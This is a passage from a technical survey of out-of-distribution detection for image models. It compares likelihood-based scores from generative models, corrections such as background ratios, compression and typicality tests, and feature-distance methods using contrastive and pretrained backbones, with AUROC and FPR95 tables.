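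Le Lan and Dinh reply, correctly, that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes every density positive, but the densities could still be tiny. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level, and a house number differs from a photograph by ten levels in each of its 3,072 values. The Gaussian centred on the photograph then has a density e^153,600 times lower at the house number than at the photograph. A perfect model of slightly noisy photographs would still assign extremely low densities to house numbers.

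### Low-dimensional regions

Kamkari and colleagues accept that house numbers lie outside the distribution of CIFAR-10 images and ask how a model can give them a high density without generating them. They explain this using local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which an image can vary while staying in a region of high density. Simple images have fewer such directions.

One example is a model in three dimensions with two Gaussian parts. The familiar part holds 99.9% of the probability and has standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.00001, so it is practically a flat sheet with dimension 2. The unfamiliar part holds 0.1% and has standard deviations of 0.00001, 1 and 0.00001, so it is practically a line with dimension 1. The line is 100,000 times thinner than the sheet in one direction, which multiplies its density by 100,000. Its peak is therefore about 100 times as dense as the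 sheet's, even though only one sample in a thousand would come from the line.

This also explains why the reversal is asymmetric. If the unfamiliar images varied in more directions than the familiar ones, the model could assign them a high density only by assigning them a lot of probability, so it would generate them.

The resulting detector uses two thresholds, flagging an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its local dimension is low. To estimate this dimension for a flow, Kamkari and colleagues compute the matrix of derivatives from latent values to pixel values and count its singular values above a cut-off τ, because a tiny singular value marks a direction in which the image hardly varies. For a diffusion model, they add slight noise to the image many times and collect the directions in which the network would correct it. These corrections should point straight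 back to the region of likely images, along directions in which such images do not vary. Subtracting the number of these directions from the number of pixel values gives the dimension. They set τ by matching the estimates to those of a simpler method on familiar images, so this step needs no unfamiliar data.

The table gives AUROC in percent for likelihood alone and for likelihood combined with dimension.

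| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Flow, likelihood | Flow, both | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 6.3 | 93.6 | 6.4 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 39.1 | 65.5 | 36.0 | 64.8 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 7.3 | 95.1 | 24.0 | 91.2 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 8.5 | 86.4 | 95.2 | 95.9 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 99.6 |

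The gains on the worst pairs are large, and dimension clearly carries information that likelihood lacks. However, the figures are optimistic because many settings of the two thresholds accept the same share of familiar images, and Kamkari and colleagues count only the best setting for each share. A developer without unfamiliar images could not tell which setting is best. Counting this way also ensures that the combination never does worse than likelihood alone, because the dimension threshold can always be set so low that it has no effect.

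Portraits remain hard for the CIFAR-10 models to detect. A normalized autoencoder, which is designed for detection and gives up some sample quality, reached 88.7% on the same pair of datasets. The dimension estimates for diffusion models also differ a lot from those of older methods, although the detector only requires them to be in the right order.

### Conflicts and combinations

The explanations differ mainly on whether house numbers lie within the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images. The typical-set explanation requires that they do, as does the claim that low entropy would make even a perfect model fail. Zhang and colleagues and Kamkari and colleagues assume that they don't, which is more plausible because a process that collects photographs of animals and vehicles seems very unlikely ever to produce a close-up of a house number.

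Kamkari and colleagues nevertheless reject model error as the cause. They argue that the reversal cannot come from a poor fit to real clothing, because flows also assign higher likelihoods to digits than to the flows' own samples. But the example of the million images has the same property. Nearly all of that model's samples are familiar images, each slightly less likely than any unfamiliar one. Low dimension is better understood as describing where such errors can go unnoticed, because a thin region can have a high density while containing almost no probability.

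That does not explain why the errors fall on house numbers and digits rather than on other thin regions. Kamkari and colleagues use the work on coupling layers to explain this. A model that has learned to predict pixels from their neighbours will predict smooth images well, whatever they show. Smooth images tend to have low variance, low entropy and low dimension, so each of these properties correlates with the failure.

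Work from 2026 supports this combined account without proving it. Lu, Hao and Chen found similar rankings across very different models, which suggests that the preference for smooth images doesn't depend on coupling layers. The reversal was rare in the tabular data of Kim, Phee and Yoon, which also fits, since such data have fewer correlations to exploit. Kirichenko and colleagues had earlier trained flows on one class of particle-physics measurements and tested them on the other. All four AUROCs were between 70% and 88%, far from perfect but better than chance. The flow-matching results of Bomatter, Geary and Gouk show that better image generation has not removed the problem. The example of the million images suggests that this is because good samples require accuracy only where most of the probability lies, while the errors that matter for detection lie elsewhere.

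## Scores that correct the likelihood

If generative models assign higher likelihoods to smooth images regardless of content, a detector could measure that effect separately and remove it. Several corrections do this by dividing the likelihood by the likelihood under a second, less specific model. Others use a single model but flag both unusually high and unusually low likelihoods.

### Ratio to a background model

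In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one element at a time, to predict each letter of bacterial DNA from the letters before it. The model's likelihood barely separated known from unknown bacteria, with an AUROC of 62.6%. The likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the share of letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. An unknown bacterium can easily have the same GC-content as a known one.

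They therefore treat an input as a mixture of background, such as letter frequencies or the empty parts of an image, and content specific to the familiar data. A second model p₀ should capture only the background. The score is

LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p₀(x),

and the detector flags inputs with a low score. This is the idea that relative Mahalanobis distance later applied to features.

The background model has the same architecture as the main one but is trained on corrupted data. In every training input, the developer selects each position with probability μ and replaces its value with a random one. A μ between 0.1 and 0.3 destroys most specific patterns but leaves the overall statistics roughly intact. The developer can also penalise large weights, with strength λ, to keep the model from learning fine detail.

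Suppose a picture of clothing has 300 background pixels and 484 others, and a picture of a digit has 600 and 184. Both models encode each background pixel in 0.5 bits. For each of the other pixels, the main model uses 5 bits in the clothing and 7 in the digit, while the background model uses 7 in both. The main model uses 2,570 bits in total for the clothing and 1,588 for the digit, so it gives the digit a far higher likelihood. The background model uses 3,538 and 1,588 bits. The log-likelihood ratio is the difference between the two models' totals, which is 968 bits for the clothing and zero for the digit, so it correctly ranks the clothing above the digit. Ratios measured on real images were similar, close to zero for digits and mostly positive for clothing.

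The table gives AUROC in percent. The DNA data are the bacterial fragments also used to test relative Mahalanobis distance. Researchers discovered the familiar classes before 2011 and the unfamiliar ones after 2016.

| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Likelihood | Ratio | Mahalanobis distance | 20 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 8.9 | 99.4 | 94.2 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 9.5 | 93.0 | 72.8 | 94.6 |
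| Known bacteria, new bacteria | 62.6 | 75.5 | 52.5 | 69.5 |

The ratio repaired both image reversals and did best on DNA, where bacteria genetically further from the known classes were easier to detect.

The method is sensitive to μ and λ. Ren and colleagues usually tuned them on a separate unfamiliar dataset, but they also tried using familiar images with 2% of the pixels replaced, which requires no unfamiliar data. With clothing as the familiar data, tuning on these altered images gave μ = 0.1 and λ = 100. This setting reached an AUROC of 95.8% on digits but only 41.4% on NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. Raising μ to 0.3 increased the NotMNIST AUROC to 79.8%.

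The correction also doesn't transfer reliably to other kinds of model. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied it to Glow with μ = 0.15. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the AUROC was 6.4% with or without the ratio. The two scores were within 0.1 points of each other on every other unfamiliar dataset they tried with that model, so subtracting the background term hardly changed the ranking. They suspect that only some models, such as autoregressive ones, separate into background and content as the method assumes.

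### Subtracting the size of a compressed file

A lossless image compressor can take the place of the background model. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, propose the score

S(x) = −log₂ p_θ(x)/D − L(x),

where D is the number of values in the image and L(x) is the size of its compressed file in bits, divided by D. A higher score means a less familiar image. The developer trains only the generative model, since formats such as PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF already exist, and has no settings to tune apart from the choice of compressor.

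Two results suggest that an image's complexity affects its likelihood. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between log-likelihood and compressed size, a measure of complexity, was −0.90 or stronger across twelve datasets with every compressor. Averaging images of random noise over larger and larger blocks, until each was a single colour, made them simpler and steadily raised their likelihood.

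Suppose FLIF compresses a photograph to 1,600 bytes and a house number to 1,120 bytes. A PixelCNN trained on photographs needs the equivalent of 1,200 bytes for the photograph and 820 for the house number, so by likelihood alone the house number is more familiar. Subtracting the FLIF size from the PixelCNN size gives scores of −400 bytes for the photograph and −300 for the house number, or −1.04 and −0.78 bits per dimension. The house number has the higher score, so it now counts as less familiar. These sizes are close to the averages that Zhang and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 and SVHN in their study of PixelCNN likelihoods.

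With Glow and FLIF, the correction raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers from 8.3% to 95.0%, and against traffic signs from 60.9% to 93.1%. The correction helped less on images that resemble CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose from 58.2% to 73.6% with Glow but only from 52.6% to 53.5% with PixelCNN++. For TinyImageNet, it fell from 64.2% to 58.9% with PixelCNN++.

Even the 73.6% overstates how well the score detects unfamiliar images, because Serrà and colleagues compared those images with training images. The same comparison gave an AUROC of 61.8% for new CIFAR-10 images, when a score unaffected by overfitting would have given 50%. Part of the apparent success on CIFAR-100 therefore comes from distinguishing new images from training images.

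The choice of compressor also affects the results. For a Glow model trained on clothing and tested on digits, the AUROC was 99.7% with FLIF, 84.1% with PNG and 49.3% with JPEG2000, but JPEG2000 did slightly better than FLIF for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. Wang and colleagues found that a compressor-based ratio did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 39%, for a PixelSNAIL model (a relative of PixelCNN) trained on TinyImageNet and tested on CIFAR-10.

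### Ratio to a local model

If models rate smooth images highly because neighbouring pixels predict each other, the natural reference is a model that uses only neighbouring pixels. Zhang and colleagues built one by restricting a PixelCNN to earlier pixels at most three rows or columns away. They divide the likelihood of the full model by that of the local model:

log p_full(x) − log p_local(x).

The developer trains two models, both on undamaged familiar images. The table gives the bits per dimension that each needs after training on CIFAR-10.

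| Images | Full model | Local model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 | 0.13 |
| House numbers | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0.00 |
| CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 | 0.02 |

Using the whole image instead of only nearby pixels saves about 400 bits per CIFAR-10 image, about 60 per portrait and practically none per house number. The structure that the full model has learned beyond nearby pixels therefore helps mainly with familiar images. This result, from a model without coupling layers, supports the earlier explanation that local prediction causes the reversal.

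The AUROC was 96.9% for house numbers, 94.9% for portraits, and 100% for digits under a model trained on clothing. The published comparison table lists 73.6% and 53.5% for the compression score on portraits, but those are the results Serrà and colleagues gave for CIFAR-100. Their results for portraits were 86.3% with Glow and 77.6% with PixelCNN++, so the lead over the compression score is smaller than the table shows.

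The method depends on choosing the right neighbourhood size. As the neighbourhood grows, the local model approaches the full one and the ratio approaches a constant, which cannot separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues left out CIFAR-100 because they consider its classes too close to those of CIFAR-10, so their results do not cover near OOD.

### Testing for typicality

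The typical-set explanation suggests flagging likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* turns this into a test for a batch of M inputs. The detector computes

|−(1/M) ∑ log p_θ(x_m) − Ĥ|,

where Ĥ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. It flags the whole batch if the difference exceeds a threshold.

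The method requires no second model. To set the threshold, the developer draws 50 random batches of size M from held-out familiar images, computes the difference for each, and takes the 99th percentile.

With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, while flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. With a Glow trained on clothing images, it flagged 14% of batches of two digit images and all batches of ten. Serrà and colleagues list the 42% and 14% as AUROCs in their comparison table, but these figures are the shares of batches flagged at a fixed threshold.

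Single inputs are hard to judge because familiar images differ a lot in likelihood. In 2018 measurements, the CIFAR-10 average was 1.075 bits per dimension above the house-number average. Suppose the values for single CIFAR-10 images are normally distributed around their average with a standard deviation of 0.6. A threshold that accepts 99% of them must allow deviations of about 1.55, so the average house-number image passes. Averaging over M images divides the standard deviation by √M. The threshold drops to 1.09 for batches of two, about the size of the gap between the two averages, and to 0.49 for batches of ten.

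Batches help only if their members come from the same source, as the frames from one camera might. One unfamiliar image among nine familiar ones would shift the average only a tenth as much as ten unfamiliar images would. A developer who has to accept or reject each request separately can't benefit from batching.

Larger batches don't help if unfamiliar inputs have the same average likelihood as the training data. With a Glow model trained on CelebA, CIFAR-10 images had an average likelihood closer to the training average than held-out CelebA images did. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch.

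Wang and colleagues looked for a version that works on single images by treating the thousands of pixel values as a sequence. The detector examines an autoregressive model's errors in predicting each value. If the model is right about familiar images, their errors should be uncorrelated after scaling. The score is

Q = d ∑ ρ̂_l², summed over chosen distances l,

where d is the number of values and ρ̂_l is the measured correlation between errors l positions apart. Even a weak correlation produces a large Q when d is in the thousands.

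With PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, this score had an AUROC of 97% for portraits and 83% for house numbers, compared with 77% and 69% for a two-sided likelihood test. But when PixelSNAIL was trained on TinyImageNet and tested on house numbers, the score's AUROC was only 62%, compared with 93% for the two-sided test.

### Judging several statistics together

A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of a latent term and a volume term, so it can be typical even when both terms are unusual. Suppose familiar images have a latent term of about −50 and a volume term of about 40, each with a standard deviation of 2. An unfamiliar image with terms of −60 and 50 has the same total of −10, so a typicality test accepts it, although each term is five standard deviations from its usual value.

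Morningstar and colleagues therefore judge the statistics separately. Their method takes its name from the density of states in physics, which counts how many configurations of a system share a given value of some quantity. The developer computes several statistics T_j for every training image and fits a smoothed histogram q_j to each. The score for a new image is

∑ log q_j(T_j(x)),

and the detector flags low values. For Glow, the statistics are the log-likelihood and its two terms. For a VAE, they are five quantities related to its lower bound. A variant replaces the histograms with a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the combined values. Neither version requires training another generative model.

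This explains why the typicality test works poorly with portraits. For a Glow trained on CelebA, CIFAR-10 images have ordinary total likelihoods but stand out when the two terms of the likelihood are plotted against each other. Considering the terms separately also helped identify house numbers, whose high volume term had raised their likelihood.

The table gives AUROC in percent for Glow models trained on CIFAR-10. Morningstar and colleagues computed every score from the same trained Glows, except the background ratio, which also requires a background model. The typicality score here uses single images.

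| Score | House numbers | CelebA | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 6.4 | 91.4 | 52.0 |
| Background ratio | 6.4 | 91.4 | 52.0 |
| WAIC | 14.3 | 92.8 | 53.2 |
| Typicality | 87.0 | 84.8 | 54.8 |
| Density of states, histograms | 97.3 | 97.6 | 56.9 |

Typicality did worse than plain likelihood on portraits. These images already had low likelihoods, and the two-sided test also penalises familiar images for having high likelihoods. Density of states performed best on all three datasets, but was barely better than chance on CIFAR-100.

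### Disagreement between models

WAIC, short for Watanabe-Akaike information criterion, uses several generative models trained independently on the same data. Choi and colleagues score an input by

WAIC(x) = average of log p_θ(x) − variance of log p_θ(x),

with the average and the variance taken over the models. An input gets a low score if its likelihood is low or if the models disagree about it. The method multiplies the training cost, fivefold in their experiments.

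"WAIC, but Why?" reports that, with five Glows trained on CIFAR-10, WAIC raised the AUROC from 7.5% to 100% for house numbers and from 75.6% to 99.7% for portraits. The result puzzled the researchers because, in a simulation with Gaussians, WAIC was highest at the centre, like the likelihood, so it should not recognise inputs whose likelihood is too high for them to be typical. They suggested that the likelihoods of house numbers depend strongly on a model's random starting point and settings.

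Others did not find the same effect. Ren and colleagues got 14.6% with five PixelCNN++ models, close to the 14.3% that Morningstar and colleagues got with Glow. The typicality paper reports that house numbers scored at least as high as CIFAR-10 images with its own five Glow models. Changing the optimiser and stopping training early, two differences from the original experiment, did not affect this result.

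The formula can give different results depending on the base of the logarithm, because the variance is in squared units. Switching from natural logarithms to base 2 multiplies the average by 1.44 but the variance by 2.08, which can change the ranking. Nobody has shown that this explains the conflicting results. Whatever the cause, a method that falls from 100% to 14% on the same pair of datasets is hard to rely on.

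WAIC made little difference on credit card transactions, where plain likelihood already worked. Choi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 94.7% for detecting fraud with WAIC, compared with 94.6% for a single VAE.

### Corrections for VAEs

A VAE's encoder may propose poor latent vectors for unfamiliar images. Likelihood regret uses the resulting loss as a score. The detector keeps the image-generating part of the VAE fixed and searches for the proposal q that gives the highest lower bound ℒ for the input in question. The regret is the improvement over the encoder's own proposal:

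R(x) = max_q ℒ(x; q) − ℒ(x; q_encoder).

Suppose the search raises the bound from −2,000 to −1,995 for a familiar image and from −1,500 to −1,440 for an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar image has the higher bound both before and after the search, but its regret is 60 rather than 5. The method needs no extra training, but it must run an optimisation for every input. It can fail if the encoder also works well on unfamiliar images, as it might on near-OOD images, and it does not apply to flows or PixelCNNs, which have no encoder output to improve.

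Hierarchical VAEs have several levels of latent variables. The lower levels tend to store texture and fine detail, while the higher levels tend to store overall structure. A detector can compute the lower bound on the likelihood twice. The first time, it infers all levels from the image. The second time, it infers only the higher levels and draws the lower ones from the distribution the model predicts given the higher ones. If the second bound is much lower than the first, the higher levels have failed to describe the image, which is a sign that it is unfamiliar. This resembles the likelihood ratio between a full model and a local model, except that one VAE supplies both terms. The method works only if the higher levels capture content, and the developer has to choose where to divide the levels.

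### Diffusion models as detectors

Most early detectors based on diffusion models used reconstruction error. The detector adds noise to an input, lets the model remove it, and measures how much the result differs from the original. An unfamiliar image should change more because the model makes it look more like the training images. The amount of noise is hard to choose. The model can restore even an unfamiliar image if the image is smooth and little noise was added, but a lot of noise leaves so little of the original that even a familiar image may come back as a different one.

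Goodier and Campbell use the likelihood bound instead. They found that an image's complexity strongly affects the part of the bound that comes from low noise levels. Their complexity-corrected likelihood ratio compensates for this effect. They report results comparable to those of the best detectors based on other generative models.

A third approach uses the path between an image and pure noise. Heng, Thiery and Soh, whose plain likelihood bound had failed on images of house numbers, measure how fast the path changes and how sharply it bends. The method does not require the path to end at a familiar image, so one model can be used for several familiar datasets.

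Diffusion-based scores can respond to resizing, as one did in a comparison of CIFAR-10 with portraits. A high AUROC on a single pair of datasets is therefore weak evidence that a score responds to content.

### Compared with feature distances

For far OOD, the best corrected likelihoods are about as good as feature-based detectors. Density of states reached 97.3% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, compared with 97.86% for the Gaussian mixture in Deep Deterministic Uncertainty. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, the background ratio beat the Mahalanobis distance by 20 points on this pair. But the Mahalanobis distance depends heavily on the network, and the same plain distance had reached 93.92% on Lee and colleagues' ResNet.

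On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, however, feature-based detectors did much better than corrected likelihoods. Relative Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 89.71% and the Gaussian mixture 91.34%, while most corrected likelihoods stayed below 60%. The compression score reached 73.6%, but in a comparison with training images. The feature-based detectors use networks trained with class labels, so they learn which differences between photographs matter. A generative model learns about photographs in general, without that guidance, and may rate a picture of a new animal as no more unusual than a picture of a familiar one.

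Methods that use class labels do not always perform better. On the bacterial DNA, the background ratio scored 75.5%, compared with the 68.98% later reported for relative Mahalanobis distance. The two results come from different networks, but they suggest that a generative model can be the better choice when a classifier's features are poor.

House numbers may also be easier to detect than these scores suggest. Wang and colleagues applied their correlation test to the errors of a linear model that predicts each pixel value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the test had an AUROC of 95% for house numbers. A linear model doesn't represent what an image shows, so the popular pairs of datasets differ enough in low-level statistics to be separated without that information. Good results on these pairs are therefore weak evidence that a method can detect new content.

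### What the reference model assumes

The plain likelihood treats the density q of unfamiliar inputs as constant. Each ratio replaces this constant with an estimate from a background model, a compressor or a local model, and works best if real unfamiliar inputs are probable under that estimate.

These corrections use outside knowledge to different degrees. A compressor such as FLIF is the product of years of engineering around the patterns common in images. Random pixel replacement depends on a judgement about which structure counts as background, and tuning the replacement rate on another dataset adds more outside knowledge. The local model is trained only on familiar images, but the choice to separate near from distant pixels still comes from experience with images. Wang and colleagues likewise improved their test by keeping only vertical correlations in the image.

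An ideal compressor would avoid most of this dependence. For any source of inputs that a computer program can describe, it needs at most a fixed number of bits more than a code designed for that source, roughly the length of the program. A ratio to such a compressor would therefore respond to almost any kind of novelty, provided the evidence outweighs these extra bits. But no program can compute the ideal compressed length, and real compressors only give an upper bound on it. The drop from 99.7% with FLIF to 49.3% with JPEG2000 shows how far a real compressor can be from the ideal.

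Typicality, density of states and WAIC use no explicit q, so they make a weaker assumption about which inputs will arrive. They can still miss unfamiliar inputs whose statistics match those of familiar ones, and the developer must choose which statistics to compare.

Using outside knowledge therefore weakens the claim to detect arbitrary novelty, but treating q as constant is also an assumption, and it let house numbers pass as photographs. More specific knowledge can also improve detection. Zhang and colleagues cite results for CIFAR-10 against house numbers in which a Glow's likelihood was compared first with PNG and then with a second Glow trained on a larger, general collection of images. The AUROC was 75.4% with PNG and 93.9% with the second Glow, but the second method requires a suitable collection of images.

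## How pretraining and fine-tuning change the distances

The plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 74.91% on a network trained from scratch and 94.42% on a fine-tuned vision transformer, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. The formula was the same, but the features differed because they depend on the network's design and on everything it learned in training.

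### What classification training leaves out

Classification training can cause feature collapse because it rewards a network only for separating the known classes, so the network may discard information that would reveal a new one. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using two-dimensional points whose second coordinate was useful only for recognising unfamiliar points. A density score on the features of a network trained only to classify had an AUROC of 67%. Adding contrastive training, which rewards a network for telling individual examples apart and so requires both coordinates, raised it to 100%.

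### Contrastive training

In its basic form, contrastive training needs no labels. For each image in a batch of N, the developer makes two altered copies, for example by cropping, flipping or recolouring it. The network computes a feature vector for each of the 2N copies, and a small additional network converts these into vectors u of length 1. If copy j comes from the same image as copy i, the loss for copy i is

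ℓᵢ = −log [exp(uᵢ·uⱼ/τ) / ∑ exp(uᵢ·uₖ/τ)], summed over all copies k other than i.

The product uᵢ·uⱼ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The temperature τ sets how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity.

Suppose a batch has two images, τ is 0.5, and a copy of a truck photograph has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner. If the other image shows a bird and both of its copies have a similarity of 0.1 to the truck, the partner makes up 71% of the sum and the loss is 0.34. If the other image shows a different truck whose copies both have a similarity of 0.8, the partner's share drops to 38% and the loss rises to 0.97. Training therefore pushes the two trucks apart even though they belong to the same class. To separate them, the network has to encode details that vary between trucks, some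 of which may also distinguish trucks from an unfamiliar kind of vehicle.

Winkens and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the classification loss and the contrastive loss together. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, this generally improved detection of the CIFAR-100 classes. The improvement was largest for classes that resemble those in CIFAR-10, such as leopards, which look like cats and dogs.

The benefit extends beyond Gaussian scores to kNN distance. Sun and colleagues found that contrastive training with labels lowered the average FPR95 of kNN distance on CIFAR-10 from 29.15% to 11.07%.

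### Detecting novelty without labels

*SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) describes a detector that uses no class labels. The developer trains a network on familiar images with the contrastive loss, scales the feature vectors to unit length, and computes one average and one covariance matrix for all the images. An input's score is its squared Mahalanobis distance to that average. Features from the network's last block gave the best detection overall, and a single cluster worked best with them. Dividing the images into several clusters helped with features from earlier layers.

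The table shows AUROC in percent from Sehwag and colleagues' comparison. SSD+ is their version for labelled data. Its loss pulls together all images of a class instead of only the two copies of one image.

| Method | Uses labels | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, house numbers | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | yes | 95.9 | 89.8 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
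| Mahalanobis distance | yes | 99.4 | 90.5 | 94.5 | 55.3 |
| Winkens and colleagues | yes | 99.5 | 92.9 | 95.6 | 78.3 |
| SSD | no | 99.6 | 90.6 | 94.9 | 69.6 |
| SSD+ | yes | 99.9 | 93.4 | 98.2 | 78.3 |

SSD matches or beats the Mahalanobis distance on a network trained with labels in all four columns. It also does far better than the likelihoods of generative models, which, like SSD, need no labels.

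The results in the last column are less favourable. SSD is 8 points worse than softmax confidence, and the two contrastive methods that use labels are only 0.3 points better, although Winkens and colleagues used a network four times as wide. Even the 78.3% for SSD+ comes from softmax confidence, because the Mahalanobis distance reached only 72.1% on the same features. The 55.3% for the supervised network is unusually low. Ren and colleagues got 74.91% on this pair with another network trained from scratch, so supervised features may be better than they appear in the table.

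Sehwag and colleagues also compared contrastive and supervised features on 23 pairs of datasets, using the Mahalanobis distance for both. The contrastive features had a higher AUROC on 15 pairs and a lower one on five. They did worst on ImageNet-O, which contains ordinary photographs of objects outside the thousand ImageNet classes. There they scored 45.2%, below chance, compared with 75.5% for the supervised features. Without labels, a single Gaussian describes ImageNet photographs in general, and a photograph of a new kind of object may fit it well.

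A few unfamiliar examples can fill this gap. Sehwag and colleagues fitted a second Gaussian to five images from each unfamiliar class and subtracted the distance to it, which raised the AUROC on ImageNet-O to 93.3%. This requires the developer to know which unfamiliar classes will arrive. Extra unlabelled familiar images are easier to get and can also help. With STL-10, a small dataset of object photographs, adding 10,000 unlabelled images to the 5,000 training images raised the AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 94.7% to 99.4%.

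A more recent method groups the contrastive features into clusters and measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest one. In *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Salhab, Ameyed and colleagues (2025) report an AUROC of 99.9% for separating CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers. SSD had already reached 99.6% on this pair, so the result is little evidence of how well the method handles harder cases.

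### Choosing what the network should ignore

Contrastive training makes features insensitive to whatever alterations the developer uses to make copies of each training image. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) showed how much this choice affects detection. It treated each CIFAR-10 class in turn as familiar and the other nine as unfamiliar, then averaged the AUROC over the ten classes. Ordinary contrastive training reached 87.9%. Adding rotated images to the copies whose features are pulled together lowered this to 76.5%, because the features then carried less information about orientation.

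CSI treats a rotated image as a different image, and its loss pushes the rotated image away from the original. The rotated images act as artificial near-OOD examples. CSI also trains the network to predict how far each image was rotated. Pushing the rotated images away raised the AUROC to 91.6%, and adding the prediction task raised it to 94.3%.

The basic CSI score multiplies the cosine similarity to the closest training image by the length of the feature vector:

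s(x) = ‖z(x)‖ · max over m of cos(z(x), z(x_m)).

A higher score means a more familiar input. Tack and colleagues include the length of the feature vector because contrastive training tends to make it greater for familiar images. Müller and Hein found that this tendency is not reliable in ordinary pretrained networks, so the score suits contrastively trained ones. The full CSI score also averages over rotations of the input and uses the rotation classifier.

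Rotation is a poor choice for some data. A rotated texture still looks like an ordinary texture. When textures were the familiar data, CSI with rotation did worse than plain contrastive training, while CSI with added noise did better. A developer therefore has to judge which changes would make an image unfamiliar, much as they have to judge what counts as background when correcting likelihoods.

Tack and colleagues also found that the widely used resized LSUN and ImageNet test images released by Liang and colleagues contain traces of faulty resizing, which a detector can pick up without recognising new content. With correctly resized images, CSI's AUROC fell from 97.5% to 90.3% on LSUN and from 97.6% to 93.3% on ImageNet. High scores on the older versions are therefore partly due to these traces.

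### Large pretrained transformers

All the networks compared so far were trained only on the familiar dataset. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection with about 21,000 classes, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100 in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The best earlier AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data was about 85%. The table shows their results in percent.

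| Pretrained network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis AUROC | Softmax AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, ResNet-50 | 87.01 | 81.71 | 81.15 |
| BiT, larger ResNet | 91.55 | 90.10 | 83.69 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.40 | 95.31 | 90.22 |
| ViT | 90.95 | 95.53 | 91.89 |
| ViT with ResNet layers | 91.71 | 96.23 | 92.08 |

The 96.23% was a large improvement on a pair of datasets that people also find hard. Fort and colleagues reached an AUROC of about 96% when they sorted the images themselves, in a version of the task that only required them to remember the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

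Large-scale pretraining did not guarantee this result. The smaller BiT network was also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but its AUROC was below the earlier record. The larger BiT network classified CIFAR-100 slightly better than the plain ViT, but its Mahalanobis AUROC was more than five points lower.

Labels in pretraining also helped. Fort and colleagues compared a ViT pretrained with labels to one pretrained without them, using a method called DINO. They fine-tuned both, but stopped early on the ViT pretrained with labels so that each classified about 89% of images correctly. The ViT pretrained with labels reached 93.05%, compared with 88.78% for the DINO ViT.

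### DINO, CLIP and masked-image backbones

Most recent tests use ImageNet as the familiar data and take their backbones from the many publicly available ones. In 2026, Janiak and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis distance on backbones pretrained in very different ways. DINOv2, a successor to DINO, learned without labels from 142 million images. CLIP learned to match images with their captions. MAE and EVA-02 learned by masked-image training, in which the network receives only part of an image and predicts the rest.

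The table shows the average FPR95, in percent, over five unfamiliar datasets. "Scaled" means unit-length features, and all networks are "base" size except the two marked large.

| Backbone | Accuracy (%) | Plain | Plain, scaled | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, no fine-tuning | 83.0 | 33.8 | 34.5 | 41.4 |
| EVA-02, no fine-tuning | 82.0 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 44.0 |
| EVA-02, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 84.2 | 37.6 | 37.4 | 40.3 |
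| MAE, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 83.5 | 43.5 | 40.3 | 41.7 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 84.7 | 40.2 | 38.2 | 40.3 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on 12,000 classes, then ImageNet | 85.4 | 33.5 | 27.8 | 32.5 |
| Large ViT, ImageNet-21k labels, then ImageNet | 83.6 | 25.3 | 28.2 | 26.9 |
| Large DeiT3, ImageNet-21k labels, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 36.6 | 34.2 | 37.6 |

DINOv2 works well with the plain distance and no fine-tuning, while EVA-02 in the same condition accepts more than half of the unfamiliar images. The relative distance improves EVA-02 by 9 points but makes DINOv2 worse by almost 8. CLIP improved considerably when developers fine-tuned it on a broad set of classes before ImageNet. These backbones also differ in training data and image resolution, so the table cannot show which pretraining task is best for detection.

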